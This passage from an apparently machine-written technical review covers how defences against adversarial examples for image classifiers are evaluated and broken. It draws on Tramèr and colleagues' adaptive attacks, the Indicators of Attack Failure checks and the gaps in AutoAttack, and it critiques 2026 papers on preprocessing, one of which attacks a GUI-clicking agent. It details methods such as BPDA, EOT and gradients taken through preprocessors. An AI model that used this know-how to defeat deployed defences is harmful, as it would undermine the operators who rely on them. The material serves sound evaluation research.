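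Two of the 13 cases show how a preprocessing defence can be tested inadequately. Mixup inference blends the input with other images, classifies each blend and averages the scores. The adaptive attack in the original evaluation ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, each of which had already failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, which lowered accuracy to almost the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence.

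The other preprocessor kept only the largest cosine coefficients of an image, to stop attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers attacked the classifier without the preprocessor, then showed that preprocessing the attacked images undid the attack's effect. Every step of the preprocessor was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues only had to include it in their attack. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended model.

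Tramèr and colleagues often found that designers had tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the 13 defences for variety, so breaking all of them does not give an estimate of how often published claims fail, but it does show that a test described as adaptive can still be weak.

### Automatic checks and fixed suites

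*Indicators of Attack Failure* automates part of the debugging with six checks.

| Problem | The check flags it when | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, within a distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | Keep the best point |
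| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute but not the real system | Attack every component |
| Unlimited attack fails | The attack fails even without a budget | A different loss |

Silent success was a widespread bug. At the time, the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the model.

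The second check will usually miss rounding, but the first check covers it. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.001, spread over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about 0.00002, which is rarely enough to cross a rounding cut-off.

The next table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence. "Corrected" means an attack repaired with the help of the checks. The two middle columns use APGD, an attack that adjusts its step size, with two different losses.

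| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One detector from a larger defence | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

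The JPEG result needs some care. The tested model also had an output layer that disrupts gradients, and the corrected attack used BPDA for both, so compression alone does not account for the fall from 74% to 1%. (The text gives the final accuracy as 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.)

#### What AutoAttack can miss

AutoAttack combines APGD with cross-entropy loss, APGD with DLR loss, FAB (which searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary) and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The variety helps because a loss that fails on one model can work on another, as the table shows. Defensive distillation makes a network extremely confident, which defeats APGD with cross-entropy but not with DLR. On the detector, cross-entropy works and DLR mostly fails.

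A preprocessor with a zero gradient disables three of AutoAttack's four attacks, leaving only Square Attack, which has a limited number of queries. Running the suite on the bare classifier and transferring the results doesn't solve this, as the JPEG row shows for APGD. AutoAttack also returns the original image whenever it fails on the bare classifier, and the transfer test then counts that clean image as an attack that the defence resisted.

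RobustBench tests submissions with AutoAttack. By 2022 AutoAttack displayed warnings about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flagged a model if its accuracy was lower under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, than under the three gradient attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* argues that this check can still miss faulty evaluations, since adversarial examples are harder to find without gradients.

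The paper also applied the two APGD attacks to six published robust models, five of them from RobustBench. On the RobustBench models, the attacks failed on two to five of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation, and the paper calls all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion is too strong to draw from this test alone, because a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255. The paper also did not produce a stronger attack that lowered the accuracy of any of the six models.

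### Testing in 2026

Researchers now have better tools for testing preprocessors, and attacks that use exact gradients have lowered several published robustness figures for diffusion purifiers. But some new papers test a preprocessor only against attacks that ignore it. How much this matters depends on what those papers conclude.

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested six preprocessors on networks that run on cameras and other small devices. The study computed FGSM attacks on each network without the preprocessor, then applied the preprocessor and counted how many successful attacks it reversed. At the smallest perturbation budget, the best preprocessor reversed 52.23% of successful attacks on ResNet50, 25.99% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0.

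They state that the attacker doesn't know about the defence and that the figures are therefore upper bounds, but their guide for practitioners still lists 4-bit rounding as the first recommendation for residual networks such as ResNet50, based on the 52.23% figure. That figure only measures how well rounding removes a perturbation computed without taking the rounding into account. When Chen and colleagues attacked coarse rounding on CIFAR-10 through a smooth approximation, most of the protection disappeared.

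The negative results could survive this objection, since a preprocessor that fails against a naive attacker should also fail against a better-informed one. But the measurements have other problems:

- For EfficientNetB0, the reported difference between clean and attacked images is 4.56 dB at every budget. That is a root mean square change of 59% of the full pixel range, which would destroy most pictures. Mukta and colleagues attribute it to scaling inside the network and leave it out of their image-quality analysis, but keep the recovery results. If the network really received images this damaged, no preprocessor could have repaired them.
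- ResNet50's images at a budget of 0.05 have exactly the same reported quality as MobileNetV2's at 0.1. This suggests that the same nominal budget moved ResNet50's pixels twice as far.
- At the smallest budget, 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, FGSM moves each value by about 0.13 levels. The reported quality of 51.16 dB instead matches a change of one whole level in half the values. Dropping fractions when saving the image would have this effect, because a tiny decrease then costs a full level and a tiny increase disappears.
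- Examples made on ResNet50 fooled MobileNetV2 100% of the time, and the reverse was also true, while direct attacks at the smallest budget succeeded on 94.2% and 90.8%. This is the black-box warning sign.

Running the attack with a perturbation budget of zero and checking the saved files would probably have explained the first three. Until someone repeats the experiment, its results are weak evidence that the type of network determines whether preprocessing helps.

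Mukta and colleagues also suggest using preprocessing to detect attacks, by rejecting any input for which the model's output changes a lot after preprocessing. Their evidence is that preprocessing often changes the predictions for clean images and rarely corrects those for attacked ones. If the predictions for attacked images are as stable as they say, the rule would mostly reject clean images. They leave a full test of the detector to future work, including a test against an attacker who knows about it.

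*MissClick* ran the same kind of non-adaptive test but claims no robustness against an adaptive attack. On its second model, UGround, JPEG at quality 75 reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 72.93% to 16.83% and the targeted attack's from 62.67% to 3.75%. Part of the remaining untargeted success may be due to JPEG itself. JPEG lowered clean accuracy on OS-Atlas by 5 points, so at least about 6% of the clicks that had been correct would miss without any attack.

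Neither paper ran the adaptive attack, although it would need few changes. *MissClick* already takes 100 sign steps per screenshot, and would only have to differentiate through the blur or use the slope of the cubic approximation for JPEG's rounding.
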